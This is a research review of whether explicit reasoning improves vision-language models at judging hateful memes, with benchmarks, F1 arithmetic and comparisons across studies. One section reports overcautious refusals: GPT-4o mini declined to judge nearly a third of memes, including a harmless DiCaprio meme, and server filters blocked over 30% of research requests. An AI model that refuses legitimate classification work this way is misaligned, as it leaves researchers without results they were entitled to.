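# Explicit reasoning in vision-language models for content moderation

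## Moderation tasks and the two ways a model can reach a verdict

Content moderation is the work of finding harmful material, such as hate speech or incitement to violence, and deciding what to do about it. Large platforms receive far more material than people can inspect, so software does much of the sorting. For material that combines pictures and words, one option is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model can give a verdict immediately, such as "hateful" or "not hateful", or it can first write out its reasoning about what the picture shows, what the caption adds and which rule might apply. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, and they disagree about whether it makes the verdict more accurate.

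Results conflict on whether explicit reasoning helps models that screen AI assistants. Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner-VL*, trained such a model to reason before every verdict and reported an average F1 lead of 19.27% over the runner-up (F1 is an accuracy measure, explained below). A year later, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) presented a smaller model that writes no reasoning, beats a recent reasoning model at judging assistants' responses, and is about 150 times faster. Results on hateful memes also conflict. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, observed that systems that explain first had done worse than models trained only on the labels, and then built an explain-first system that did better.

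Either result is plausible. Understanding a meme often takes several inferences, and a written chain of reasoning lets the model make them one at a time. Human moderators also want to know which group a post attacks and how, which a label alone leaves out. But a chain that names the wrong target can lead the model to the wrong verdict, and generating each word takes computing time.

### What the models have to judge

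Moderation models do two kinds of job. One is judging whether what people post, such as memes, captioned photos or adverts, breaks a platform's rules. The other is guarding an AI assistant, where a separate guard model screens users' requests, the assistant's responses, or both. In Liu and colleagues' formulation, the request can be text, an image or both, and the guard labels the request and the response separately as harmful or unharmful. The labels can differ, for example when the assistant declines a harmful request. Guards also have to work quickly because a user is waiting for the reply, while a review queue may not have that time pressure. The two jobs can involve the same material, and Liu and colleagues included images from a hateful-meme benchmark in their guard's training data.

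That benchmark is Hateful Memes, which Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, built at Facebook AI to defeat any model that looks only at the picture or only at the words. Their standard illustration is the caption "love the way you smell today". Over a photo of roses it is a compliment. Over a photo of a skunk it is an insult, although neither the skunk nor the sentence is offensive alone. (The example is merely mean; the dataset itself contains real hate speech.)

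To build the dataset, the team filtered more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States down to roughly 46,000 candidate memes, dropping those with slurs because a slur makes the label obvious from the text. Annotators then rebuilt memes over licensed stock photos and rated them against a written definition of hate speech as an attack on people based on characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability. The definition exempts attacks on terrorist organisations but includes equating such an organisation with an ethnic group, so a correct label can depend on knowing who is in the picture.

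For each hateful meme, the annotators next looked for the smallest change to the image or text that would make it harmless. The dataset's makers call the result a benign confounder. For example, the skunk could be replaced with roses, or the caption changed to "skunks have a very particular smell". When only the image changes, the same caption appears under both labels, so a model that reads only text can do no better than guess between them. Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge and dataset for research on harmful multimodal content* (2020) also says the confounders were meant to help researchers build systems that avoid false positives. The confounders worked as intended in Kiela and colleagues' first tests. On a test set where guessing gets 50%, a text-only model reached 62.8% accuracy, image-only models about 52%, and the best model using both 69.5%. Trained annotators reached 84.7%.

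The original release held exactly 10,000 memes. A competition then added a separate "unseen" test set of 2,000, which is the source of many of the results discussed here. Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, count 1,250 harmless memes and 750 hateful ones in this set. Their best model classifies 82.0% of them correctly. The human figure comes from the earlier test set, so the comparison is rough, but there is probably little room left for improvement, and differences between good systems have become small.

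Three other meme collections recur in this literature.

- MAMI, from Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 5*, covers misogyny, with 10,000 memes for training and 1,000 for testing, half of them misogynous.
- PrideMM, from Shah, Shiwakoti and colleagues (2024), in *MemeCLIP*, has 5,063 images about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement, labelled for hate, target, stance and humour.
- ArMeme, from Alam, Hasnat and colleagues (2024), in *ArMeme*, has about 6,000 Arabic memes in four classes: propaganda, not propaganda, not a meme, and other.

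Look-alikes also occur in MAMI, where nobody constructed them. In its test set, 109 of the 500 harmless memes were each wrongly flagged by at least three quarters of the 65 competing teams, while only 12 of the 500 misogynous memes were missed by that many. Fersini and colleagues found that many of the wrongly flagged memes contained stock words such as "kitchen" or "dishwasher", or close-up photos of women. Some carried a feminist message. The systems had learned typical features of misogynous memes, which don't determine a meme's meaning.

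### Direct detection and explain-then-detect

In direct detection, the model gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first. Developers can attach a classification head, a small extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of the input into a score for each class, so the model generates no text. Or they can have the model generate the label immediately as text, typically "yes" or "no".

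In explain-then-detect, the model writes its reasoning before its decision. The order matters because the model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Let $x$ be the image and instructions, $e$ the explanation and $d$ the decision. A direct detector draws $d$ from $\pi(d \mid x)$, the probability that the model assigns to each label given the input. An explain-then-detect system first draws $e$ from $\pi(e \mid x)$ and then $d$ from $\pi(d \mid e, x)$, so what the explanation gets right or wrong can affect the decision. Kmainasi and colleagues train their model to produce private reasoning, then the label, then a short explanation for the reader, which cannot affect the label because it comes afterward.

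There are three ways to make a model reason before it gives a verdict. The easiest is to ask for reasoning in the prompt. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) told OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to analyse the image, then the text, then the two together, then to state its confidence and finally to classify. Another way is to use a thinking model, which its developer has already trained to write a chain of thought by default. Training the model to reason about the moderation task itself, as Mei and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did, takes the most work.

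Many thinking models have a switch that turns reasoning on or off. The text-only Qwen3 models from Alibaba are the best documented case. With thinking on, the model writes an opening "think" tag, its reasoning, a closing tag, and then the answer. With thinking off, the software starts the model's turn with an empty pair of think tags. Because the reasoning section is already closed, the model goes straight to the answer.

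The trick works because the developers trained for it. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), they took a model that had learned to reason and fine-tuned it on a mixture of examples with reasoning and examples with an empty think block. They did this for the largest models, and the smaller ones learned both modes from the large ones' outputs, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains. Because the switch is only a learned convention, a model could in principle still reason in its visible answer.

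This report discusses two kinds of training. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), adjusts the model to make a target text $y^*$ more probable given an input $x$. It minimises $-\sum_t \log \pi(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x)$, where $t$ runs over the tokens of $y^*$. The target can be a label alone, or reasoning followed by a label.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers without a target text. A scoring rule rewards answers for qualities such as a correct label or proper format, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. The usual variant here is GRPO, which compares the scores of several answers to the same input. The model can therefore find its own way of reasoning towards the label, rather than copying someone else's reasoning as it would in SFT.

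### Scoring the verdicts

Kmainasi and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open vision-language model, got 70.2% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.694 on the 2,000 unseen Hateful Memes when it reasoned first and had no training for the task. The following counts reproduce those scores.

| | Flagged as hateful | Passed as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful (750) | 540 | 210 |
| Harmless (1,250) | 386 | 864 |

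Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, (540 + 864) / 2,000 = 70.2%. Precision is the share of flagged memes that are hateful, 540 / 926 = 58.3%. Recall is the share of hateful memes that the model flags, 540 / 750 = 72.0%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless memes that it flags, 386 / 1,250 = 30.9%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. For the hateful class, F1 is 2 × 0.583 × 0.720 / (0.583 + 0.720) = 0.644. For the harmless class, precision is 864 / 1,074, recall is 864 / 1,250 and F1 is 0.744. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, 0.694.

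The same verdicts therefore score 0.644 or 0.694 depending on the type of F1, and researchers report different types. Liu and colleagues report F1 for the harmful class, while Mei and colleagues report macro-F1 for harmful-or-not verdicts, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

Macro-F1 reveals when a classifier overwhelmingly predicts the majority class, which accuracy can hide. A model that labeled all 2,000 memes harmless would score 62.5% accuracy but only 0.385 macro-F1. One of Kmainasi and colleagues' image-only baselines scored 63.0% and 0.380, so it evidently labeled almost everything harmless.

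The arithmetic can also be used to find errors in published results. In the same set of results, Llama-4-Scout, a model from Meta, has 77.0% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.580. Both scores cannot be correct for the full set of 1,250 harmless and 750 hateful memes, because 77% accuracy on that set implies a macro-F1 of at least about 0.70. The scores may come from different subsets of the memes, but whatever the cause, that row is best left out of any argument about reasoning.

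Missing verdicts often cause errors in such tables. Selvanayagam and Kurti found that GPT-4o mini refused to judge 144 of 487 memes, nearly a third. A refusal is neither "hateful" nor "harmless", so the score depends heavily on whether the researcher drops refusals, counts them as errors or counts them as flags.

These scores don't measure how well a model would work on a real platform, where harmful posts are much rarer than in a benchmark. With the recall and false-positive rate from the table, a model checking 10,000 posts, 100 of them hateful, would catch 72 of the hateful posts and flag about 3,060 harmless ones. Some researchers therefore prefer to report recall at 1% false positives, which is the share of harmful items caught when the threshold is set to flag at most 1% of harmless items.

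### What a comparison can prove

The cleanest evidence comes from running one model twice, with reasoning on and off. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a text-only study of instruction following, notes that for Qwen3 the two conditions differ only in the signal in the prompt template. The model's weights are identical, so any systematic difference in the answers comes from the switch. *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark, ran this comparison on two text-only models. Both did worse with thinking on, and DeepSeek-v3.1's macro-F1 fell from 0.57 to 0.47. The proposed explanation, that long reasoning leads the model away from the literal rules, is plausible but remains a hypothesis.

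Even an on/off test only measures a model as its developer shipped it, and developers may have put more effort into one mode than the other. The prompt often changes along with the switch, too. Kmainasi and colleagues, for example, compare a prompt that asks for reasoning with one that does not, and disable built-in thinking only for the latter. The test also doesn't show what would happen if someone trained the model for moderation, as a platform with labelled data would probably do.

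A same-base comparison is useful for measuring the effect of training a model to reason. Researchers start from one model and one set of data, train one copy to give labels and another to reason first, and test both. This is weaker evidence than turning reasoning on and off in a single model, because the copies end up with different weights and one training recipe may have suited its copy better. A fair test needs similar effort on both recipes. Mei and colleagues found that label-only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) consistently beat SFT on reasoning, but the model itself had written the reasoning it was trained on, which happened to end in the right label. Better reasoning might have given a different result.

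Comparisons of two unrelated systems give the weakest evidence about the effect of reasoning. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a 2-billion-parameter guard beats a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard, but the two are separate designs and can differ in more than reasoning. The result shows that a guard can be good without reasoning, but not that reasoning made the other guard worse. The paper itself suggests that the gap may have more to do with the image-processing parts of the models. The same caution applies to the lead that Liu and colleagues report. Their model was trained on 123,000 examples, while its closest outside rival on harmful requests was a general-purpose model with no guard training. Some of that lead, possibly most, would have appeared without any reasoning.

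A good design can still produce a meaningless gap if the test is too small. If a model is right on a share $p$ of $n$ test items, the standard error of that share, meaning the typical amount by which it would shift with a different random draw of items, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{2000}} \approx 0.009.$$

At 80% accuracy on 2,000 memes, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78.2% to 81.8%. On MAMI's 1,000 test memes, the standard error at the same accuracy would be 1.3 points.

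Testing two models on the same memes helps somewhat, because the memes that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose they differ on 200 of the 2,000 memes, with one model right on 110 and the other on 90. The first model then leads by one percentage point, but 200 tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six.

In experiments by Kmainasi and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised one reasoning model's macro-F1 on Hateful Memes from 0.78 to 0.79. They randomly resampled the test set 10,000 times to check the gain's stability, and it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.12).

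Resampling the test items does not measure how much results vary between training runs. The same recipe gives slightly different models when the random starting conditions change, and Kmainasi and colleagues trained each model once. When Kiela and colleagues trained their much older models three times each, the standard deviation between runs reached 2.4 points of accuracy. Current models may well vary less. Still, when Kmainasi and colleagues added written reasoning to the SFT data, macro-F1 on Hateful Memes went from 0.77 to 0.78, and a difference that small between single runs cannot show whether the reasoning helped slightly or not at all.

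## Switching reasoning on in models without task training

The simplest way to test reasoning is to give a model with no moderation training the same memes twice, once with an instruction to reason and once without. Researchers call this zero-shot use because the model receives instructions but no examples of correct verdicts. Reasoning gives most models a small gain on Hateful Memes and many of them a large gain on Arabic propaganda memes, but in another study it makes a 3-billion-parameter model worse at every task.

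### Nine models on Hateful Memes

In June 2026, Kmainasi and colleagues published results for nine models on the 2,000 unseen Hateful Memes, using the pair of prompts described earlier. *Can Thinking Models Think to Detect Hateful Memes?* (2026), by Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, had presented the comparison for six of these models in March. Those six models' scores are identical in both papers, so the later paper adds three models but doesn't replicate the earlier result.

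Each cell below gives the score without reasoning, then with it. The accuracy and macro-F1 figures come from the June paper. The last two columns are calculated from those figures and the numbers of hateful and harmless memes, using the same method as the earlier counts for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The calculated values are accurate to within a point or two.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 | Hateful memes caught (%) | Harmless memes flagged (%) |
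|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 64.2 → 60.0 | 0.547 → 0.592 | 25 → 61 | 12 → 41 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B Instruct | 67.0 → 67.7 | 0.573 → 0.636 | 26 → 46 | 8 → 19 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B Thinking | 67.5 → 70.5 | 0.639 → 0.685 | 48 → 60 | 21 → 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.3 → 74.1 | 0.700 → 0.719 | 67 → 62 | 26 → 18 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 65.6 → 70.2 | 0.652 → 0.694 | 73 → 72 | 39 → 31 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.2 → 65.5 | 0.652 → 0.655 | 83 → 81 | 46 → 44 |
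| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 63.0 → 65.3 | 0.630 → 0.652 | 84 → 78 | 50 → 42 |
| Fanar-2-Oryx-IVU | 69.0 → 68.0 | 0.670 → 0.660 | – | – |
| Llama-4-Scout | 77.0 → 75.4 | 0.580 → 0.545 | – | – |

Reasoning raised macro-F1 in seven of the nine models, and the average change was +0.022. This is weak evidence of a general effect, since at least seven models would improve by chance about one time in eleven if each were equally likely to improve or worsen. Accuracy rose in six models, and the average change across all nine was 0.8 percentage points.

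Results for individual models vary widely around these averages. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gained 4.6 points of accuracy, far more than chance would explain on 2,000 memes. Gemma's gain of 0.3 points amounts to six memes. Llama-4-Scout lost 1.6 points, but the mismatch in its scores makes its row unreliable. Excluding that row, the mean macro-F1 gain is 0.029.

In the March paper, Kmainasi and colleagues suggested that the thinking version of Qwen3-VL gained most because the prompt suited its training. The results for the two Kimi models, which they added in June, only partly support that explanation. The thinking version of Kimi again gained more accuracy than the Instruct version, which its developer trained to follow instructions without a long chain of thought by default. But the Instruct version had the largest macro-F1 gain of all nine models. In June, Kmainasi and colleagues concluded that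 the benefit isn't limited to one model family, which fits the results better.

Both papers attribute the gains mainly to fewer false negatives (hateful memes that the model passes as harmless). Their explanation is that reasoning helps a model notice implicit hate. The last two columns of the table support this for only three models, Llama-3.2 and the two Kimi models, which missed more than half of the hateful memes without reasoning and caught many more with it.

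In the other four models for which the calculation works, reasoning lowered recall or left it roughly unchanged, and the gains came from fewer false alarms. With reasoning, GPT-4.1 missed about 40 more hateful memes but wrongly flagged about 100 fewer harmless ones. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which had the largest gain in accuracy, caught almost the same number of hateful memes as before, and its whole improvement came from wrongly flagging fewer harmless ones. The calculation assumes that every meme received a verdict, but its results are consistent with weighted F1, a third published score, for all seven models.

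Reasoning seems to pull models away from their starting bias. Models that rarely flagged anything flagged more, and most of those that flagged too much flagged less. Part of the effect is a change in how readily the model labels memes hateful, which a platform could also get by moving a threshold. This is clearest in Llama-3.2, whose macro-F1 rose by 0.045 while its accuracy fell by 4.2 points, because it caught more hateful memes but also flagged 41% of the harmless ones. Kimi-VL Thinking improved in a more useful way, catching 60% of hateful memes instead of 48% while its false-positive rate rose by only about two points.

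### Arabic propaganda memes

On ArMeme, the four-class Arabic collection, macro-F1 rose by an average of 0.079, more than three times the gain on Hateful Memes. Gemma's score rose by 0.19. Kmainasi and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning is essential when a model must choose among several classes in a language and a task far from its training.

That conclusion is too strong, because several models barely worked without reasoning. Of the 1,134 test memes, 746 are not propaganda, so giving every meme that label would yield 65.8% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.198. Picking among the four labels at random would yield a macro-F1 of about 0.19. Without reasoning, Llama-3.2 put roughly 95% of the memes in the "not a meme" class, although only 57 belong there, and got 7.0% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.061. Reasoning raised its macro-F1 to 0.216, barely better than giving every meme the most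 common label.

Three other models, Gemma, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and Kimi-VL Instruct, also scored below random guessing when they answered without reasoning first. Together with Llama-3.2, they account for almost three quarters of the total gain across the nine models. Reasoning certainly helped these four, but a model that does worse than chance is probably misreading the instructions or the labels, and a clearer prompt might have fixed that too. The prompts were in English, although the memes are in Arabic. The researchers chose English because earlier work found it gives more reliable outputs, and they present the choice as a way to keep the tests consistent, not as advice for real systems.

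The two models with the highest macro-F1 without reasoning both scored lower with it. GPT-4.1 fell from 0.350 to 0.290 and Llama-4-Scout from 0.340 to 0.284. Kmainasi and colleagues call GPT-4.1 the sole exception to the benefit of reasoning, which is true for accuracy and weighted F1 but not for macro-F1, their main measure. Llama-4-Scout's accuracy rose from 54.1% to 67.9% while its macro-F1 fell. This could happen if the model answered "not propaganda" more often with reasoning. Giving that answer every time would result in an accuracy only two points below 67.9%.

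Fanar, a model built for Arabic, is the best evidence that reasoning does more than help models that fail without it. Its accuracy without reasoning was a reasonable 57.3%, and reasoning still raised its macro-F1 from 0.24 to 0.33. But none of the nine models was good at this task even with reasoning. The highest score was 0.388, from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with reasoning, while XLM-RoBERTa, an older text-only classifier that the researchers trained on ArMeme, reached 0.509.

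### Two sizes of one model

Mei and colleagues included a zero-shot comparison in their study of ExPO-HM, their explain-first system for hateful memes. They tested the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, on three meme collections. They asked whether a meme is hateful and also for finer labels, such as the type of attack and the target. The table gives F1 scores in percent, first for direct detection and then for explain-then-detect.

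| Task | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes: hateful or not | 53.1 → 52.5 | 59.8 → 65.9 |
| Hateful Memes: attack type | 42.1 → 41.7 | 50.3 → 44.7 |
| Hateful Memes: target | 60.1 → 58.7 | 60.2 → 64.5 |
| MAMI: misogynous or not | 61.1 → 58.7 | 63.4 → 63.9 |
| MAMI: attack type | 48.2 → 41.7 | 50.2 → 46.5 |
| PrideMM: hateful or not | 58.6 → 52.6 | 65.2 → 59.4 |
| PrideMM: stance | 53.7 → 51.2 | 56.8 → 54.6 |
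| PrideMM: target | 48.8 → 40.8 | 51.1 → 50.2 |

With the 3B model, reasoning lowered all eight scores, by 3.5 points on average. With the 7B model, it raised three scores and lowered five, with changes ranging from a 5.8-point loss on PrideMM to a 6.1-point gain on Hateful Memes. If the 7B model had been tested on only one of these two datasets, the choice of dataset would have determined whether reasoning appeared to help.

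The Hateful Memes scores here aren't comparable with those of Kmainasi and colleagues, because Mei and colleagues used the earlier "seen" test set of 1,000 memes for the yes-or-no question. The finer labels for Hateful Memes come from a smaller set of 540 memes, and the PrideMM test set has 507. On sets of that size, a gap of one or two points is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Why the results differ

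Model size is the only one of the likely explanations that either study tested with the others held fixed. Mei and colleagues gave both versions of Qwen2.5-VL the same prompts and memes, and only the larger one ever improved with reasoning. This may be because the larger model reasoned better. Another language model compared the explanations each version gave for Hateful Memes with human-written ones, and scored the 3B model's 3.3 out of 10 and the 7B model's 5.0.

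But size can't be the only factor. On PrideMM's yes-or-no question, reasoning lowered the two versions' scores by nearly the same amount, 6.0 and 5.8 points. The nine-model comparison doesn't show a simple relation with size either. The largest gain on Hateful Memes came from a Kimi model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

Prompt wording may affect the results as much as reasoning does. For the reasoning condition, Mei and colleagues kept the question and added an instruction to put the thinking inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another, and to follow this format strictly. They adapted the instruction from a software library for reinforcement learning. In the zero-shot comparison, the reasoning condition therefore requires the model both to reason and to follow a stricter format. A small model that struggles with the format could lose points even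 if its reasoning is sound.

Factors other than reasoning can shift scores substantially. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, also tested the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL without training. They got macro-F1 scores of 62.0 on Hateful Memes, 64.2 on PrideMM and 57.4 on MAMI, while Mei and colleagues got 53.1, 58.6 and 61.1 with direct detection. The gap on Hateful Memes is bigger than any effect of reasoning in the table above. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompt wording, because the teams may have used different software and settings as well as different prompts.

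In *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models*, Van and Wu (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with and without a separate transcript of the words in the meme. On 2,000 unseen memes from the Hateful Memes dataset, adding the transcript lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 72.9%, even though the model can already read those words in the image. The same change raised the accuracy of LLaVA, an open model, from 62.2% to 64.2%. This small change in the input affected accuracy about as much as switching reasoning on, and the direction again depended on the model.

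In that study, Van and Wu focus on a prompt that defines hate speech and sets out how to weigh the image and text together. They credit the prompt with improving the models' reasoning, and they report much better results than earlier work with simple prompts. However, the earlier results come from two older models, Flamingo and OpenFlamingo, so the improvement may come from the newer models. The prompt also always asks for a short explanation before the verdict. Van and Wu did not test a version without reasoning, so their results don't separate the effect of the definition from that of the explanation.

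Fine-grained labels are another possible reason for losses. In the 7B model, reasoning raised two of the three yes-or-no scores but only one of the five scores for finer labels, and the attack-type score fell on both collections that have one. This may be because the zero-shot prompts of Mei and colleagues list attack types such as "contempt", "mocking" and "inferiority" without defining them, while annotators used written definitions to tell them apart. Without those definitions, a model can reason at length and still distinguish mocking from contempt differently than the annotators did.

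If that is right, adding category definitions to the prompt should make reasoning more useful. Mei and colleagues wrote short definitions for every category but used them only in training, not in the zero-shot comparison, so this explanation remains untested. It also doesn't explain why reasoning hurt performance on PrideMM's yes-or-no question, which needs no fine distinctions between categories. Definitions alone may not be enough, since two models in *GMP*, the text-only benchmark, got worse at applying written rules with thinking turned on.

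Mei and colleagues also report results for two more elaborate reasoning procedures that don't train the model for the task. LOREHM has a 34-billion-parameter model look up related material, use tools and reflect on its own answers. U-CoT+ turns the meme into text, then has a 14-billion-parameter language model reason about it using guidance written by people. On Hateful Memes, LOREHM scored 65.6, no better than the 65.9 that the 7B model got when simply instructed to think first, while U-CoT+ reached 72.4. On MAMI, both did much better than the 7B model, scoring 75.3 and 79.9 against its 63.9. Because these systems also differ from the 7B model in size and design, the scores don't show how much the reasoning contributes.

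### What happens to the explanations

Reasoning may worsen models' explanations of their verdicts. In the six-model study, Kmainasi and colleagues asked each model to explain its verdict with reasoning on and off, then compared the explanations with reference texts using BERTScore. This metric uses a language model's numerical representations of words to match each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, then averages the similarities. With reasoning on, BERTScore fell in all six models, by between 1.6 and 12.5 points.

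The fall means that the explanations became less like the references, but not necessarily less accurate. The references are about 100 words long and have a uniform style, because GPT-4o wrote them and human annotators then checked them. A model that has just reasoned at length may write a longer explanation, organise it differently or mention details that the reference leaves out, and any of these would lower the score of a good explanation. An explanation that names the wrong target in the right style could also score well, since most of its words would still match.

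With reasoning on, GPT-4.1 had the best macro-F1 of any model on Hateful Memes but by far the lowest BERTScore, which dropped from 0.595 to 0.470. Since it was the most accurate classifier, its low BERTScore probably doesn't mean that it understood the memes least. METEOR, a second measure that relies more on shared words, doesn't always move in the same direction as BERTScore. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, METEOR rose from 0.216 to 0.263 while BERTScore fell slightly.

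The pattern is also a little less regular than the researchers suggest in the nine-model paper, where they write that explanation quality consistently degrades on both collections. On ArMeme the average fall was 2.7 points, but Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's BERTScore rose from 0.616 to 0.627. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the two measures more carefully, as showing similarity to a reference and not whether the reasoning is valid or faithful. To find out whether reasoning makes explanations better or worse, people would have to read explanations from both conditions without knowing which was which.

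### Refusals and missing models

Most of the models in these comparisons are open, so researchers can download them and run them on their own machines. One reason for using open models is that commercial ones often return no verdict on hateful material. A filter on the company's servers may block the request before the model answers, or the model itself may refuse.

Mei and colleagues left out OpenAI's o-series, a group of commercial thinking models, because the company's servers blocked more than 30% of their requests. Xu and colleagues excluded all closed models for a similar reason. Van and Wu kept Google's Gemini in their study by setting its adjustable safety filter to the lowest level, so their results describe Gemini with a setting that an ordinary user may not have.

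Blocks on this scale would obscure the effects of reasoning, which are mostly below five points on Hateful Memes. If 30% of the verdicts are missing, accuracy on the full set could lie anywhere in a 30-point range, depending on what the model would have answered. Dropping the memes without verdicts doesn't solve the problem, because filters don't block at random. They are likely to remove memes with slurs or notorious faces and leave a different, possibly harder set. And if a model refuses more often in one condition than in the other, the two scores are for different sets of memes.

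To find out what triggers the refusals, Selvanayagam and Kurti took the 144 memes that GPT-4o mini had refused and resent each image without its caption, with a neutral request to analyse it. The model refused 72 of the images and described the other 72. The researchers conclude that images and text cause refusals equally often, and that separate filters act before the model can process the two together.

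The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. If the model refuses an image alone, the image is probably enough to cause the refusal. But if it accepts the image alone, the original refusal could have been caused by the caption, the combination of caption and image, or the request to classify hate speech, which the second test left out. Testing the caption alone would have helped to separate these. Some refusals also seem crude, since the model declined a popular, harmless meme format showing Leonardo DiCaprio laughing as well as a photo of Adolf Hitler.

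Refusals may also explain Llama-4-Scout's odd scores in the nine-model comparison. Its accuracy, macro-F1 and weighted F1 are consistent with each other only if about 27% of the memes it judged were hateful, compared with 37.5% in the full test set. The figure is the same with and without reasoning. This could happen if the model declined to judge many of the hateful memes, although a mistake in processing the results could also cause it. If the model did decline, its 77.0% accuracy, the highest in the comparison, would come mostly from calling nearly every meme harmless, which was correct for about 73% of the memes it judged.

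Because of these problems, there is little good evidence about commercial thinking models. GPT-4.1, the only closed model in the nine-model comparison, doesn't think by default, so its result shows only the effect of a reasoning prompt. Newer studies haven't filled this gap. *Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026), a meme study, used GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which both date from 2024. Its zero-shot prompt asks for a justification along with the verdict, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Xu and colleagues (September 2026) used Qwen2.5-VL, which is more than a year old.

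These results don't show how switching reasoning on affects the leading models of late 2026. A stronger model may benefit less because it can recognise a target or a cultural reference without writing out its reasoning. It may also benefit more because it makes fewer mistakes when it reasons. The gap between the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL fits the second possibility, but both are far smaller than the leading models.

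## Fine-tuning on labels and then asking for reasoning

Training a model on labelled examples improves its verdicts far more than telling it to reason does. In the ExPO-HM study, Mei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL on labels from Hateful Memes, which raised its direct-detection F1 from 59.8 to 75.0. Asking the model to reason before fine-tuning had raised F1 only to 65.9. Across the study's eight tasks, label training raised direct-detection scores by an average of 11.5 points for the 7B model and 13.2 for the 3B model. A platform with labelled data therefore needs to know whether reasoning still adds anything after this training.

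### Asking a label-trained model to reason

The table gives F1 scores in percent after SFT on labels, first when the model answers immediately and then when it reasons first.

| Task | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes: hateful or not | 71.9 → 62.3 | 75.0 → 74.5 |
| Hateful Memes: attack type | 64.3 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 58.4 |
| Hateful Memes: target | 69.3 → 63.3 | 71.1 → 69.4 |
| MAMI: misogynous or not | 77.9 → 69.2 | 78.1 → 72.8 |
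| MAMI: attack type | 61.8 → 60.1 | 63.1 → 62.6 |
| PrideMM: hateful or not | 74.3 → 63.2 | 75.6 → 68.3 |
| PrideMM: stance | 58.6 → 56.6 | 60.2 → 58.0 |
| PrideMM: target | 53.2 → 49.8 | 61.0 → 50.9 |

Reasoning lowered all sixteen scores, by an average of 5.5 points for the 3B model and 4.2 points for the 7B model. Some of the individual losses could easily be chance, such as half a point on the 1,000 test memes of Hateful Memes. But reasoning had improved the 7B model's scores on three of these tasks before training, and it improved none of them afterwards.

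Mei and colleagues explain that they trained on labels alone and changed only the prompt at test time, so the second score in each pair doesn't come from a model trained to reason. Another experiment in the paper supports this reading. When label-trained 7B models were given the reasoning prompt, their best scores for attack type and target matched the table exactly, and their best yes-or-no score was 74.1, compared with 74.5 in the table. The researchers trained separate models on yes-or-no labels and on finer labels and reported the better result for each task, so the two scores in a pair may not always come from the same weights.

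The table therefore measures how much performance drops when a model fine-tuned to answer without reasoning is asked to reason. At test time, the model had to write in a format that never appeared in its fine-tuning data. This is realistic for a platform that already has a label-trained model and now wants explanations from it, but the table doesn't show how well a model could do if its training included reasoning.

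Label training improved the verdicts the model gave after reasoning. On Hateful Memes, the 7B model's explain-then-detect score rose from 65.9 to 74.5. Its explanations didn't improve, though. The language model that compared them with human-written ones scored them 5.0 out of 10 both before and after training.

Much of the improvement on attack types came from the most common labels. F1 rose from 72.3 to 78.7 for harmless memes and from 36.6 to 43.6 for dehumanising attacks. F1 fell from 14.0 to 5.6 for claims that a group is inferior, and from 16.4 to 12.2 for mocking. The model may have learned more about which labels are common than about how to tell the rarer ones apart.

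### Training on written reasoning

One possible remedy is to include reasoning in the training examples. Mei and colleagues tried this with the model's own reasoning, keeping only responses that ended in the right label, and it consistently did worse than training on labels. This held even when the label-trained model had to reason at test time, a format it hadn't been trained on, so an unfamiliar format can't explain the result.

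One possible cause is that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses is right about half the time, so the filter lets through many explanations that name the wrong target or miss the attack. The filter may also remove the most useful examples. If the model misjudges a meme every time, it has no correct response to learn from, whereas label training can still use that meme.

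The training loss may also be a cause. SFT computes the loss over every target token, so a one-token label after 50 tokens of reasoning accounts for only about 2% of the loss terms, and most of the training goes into imitating prose. Kmainasi and colleagues similarly note that this loss treats all output tokens equally, whatever their role.

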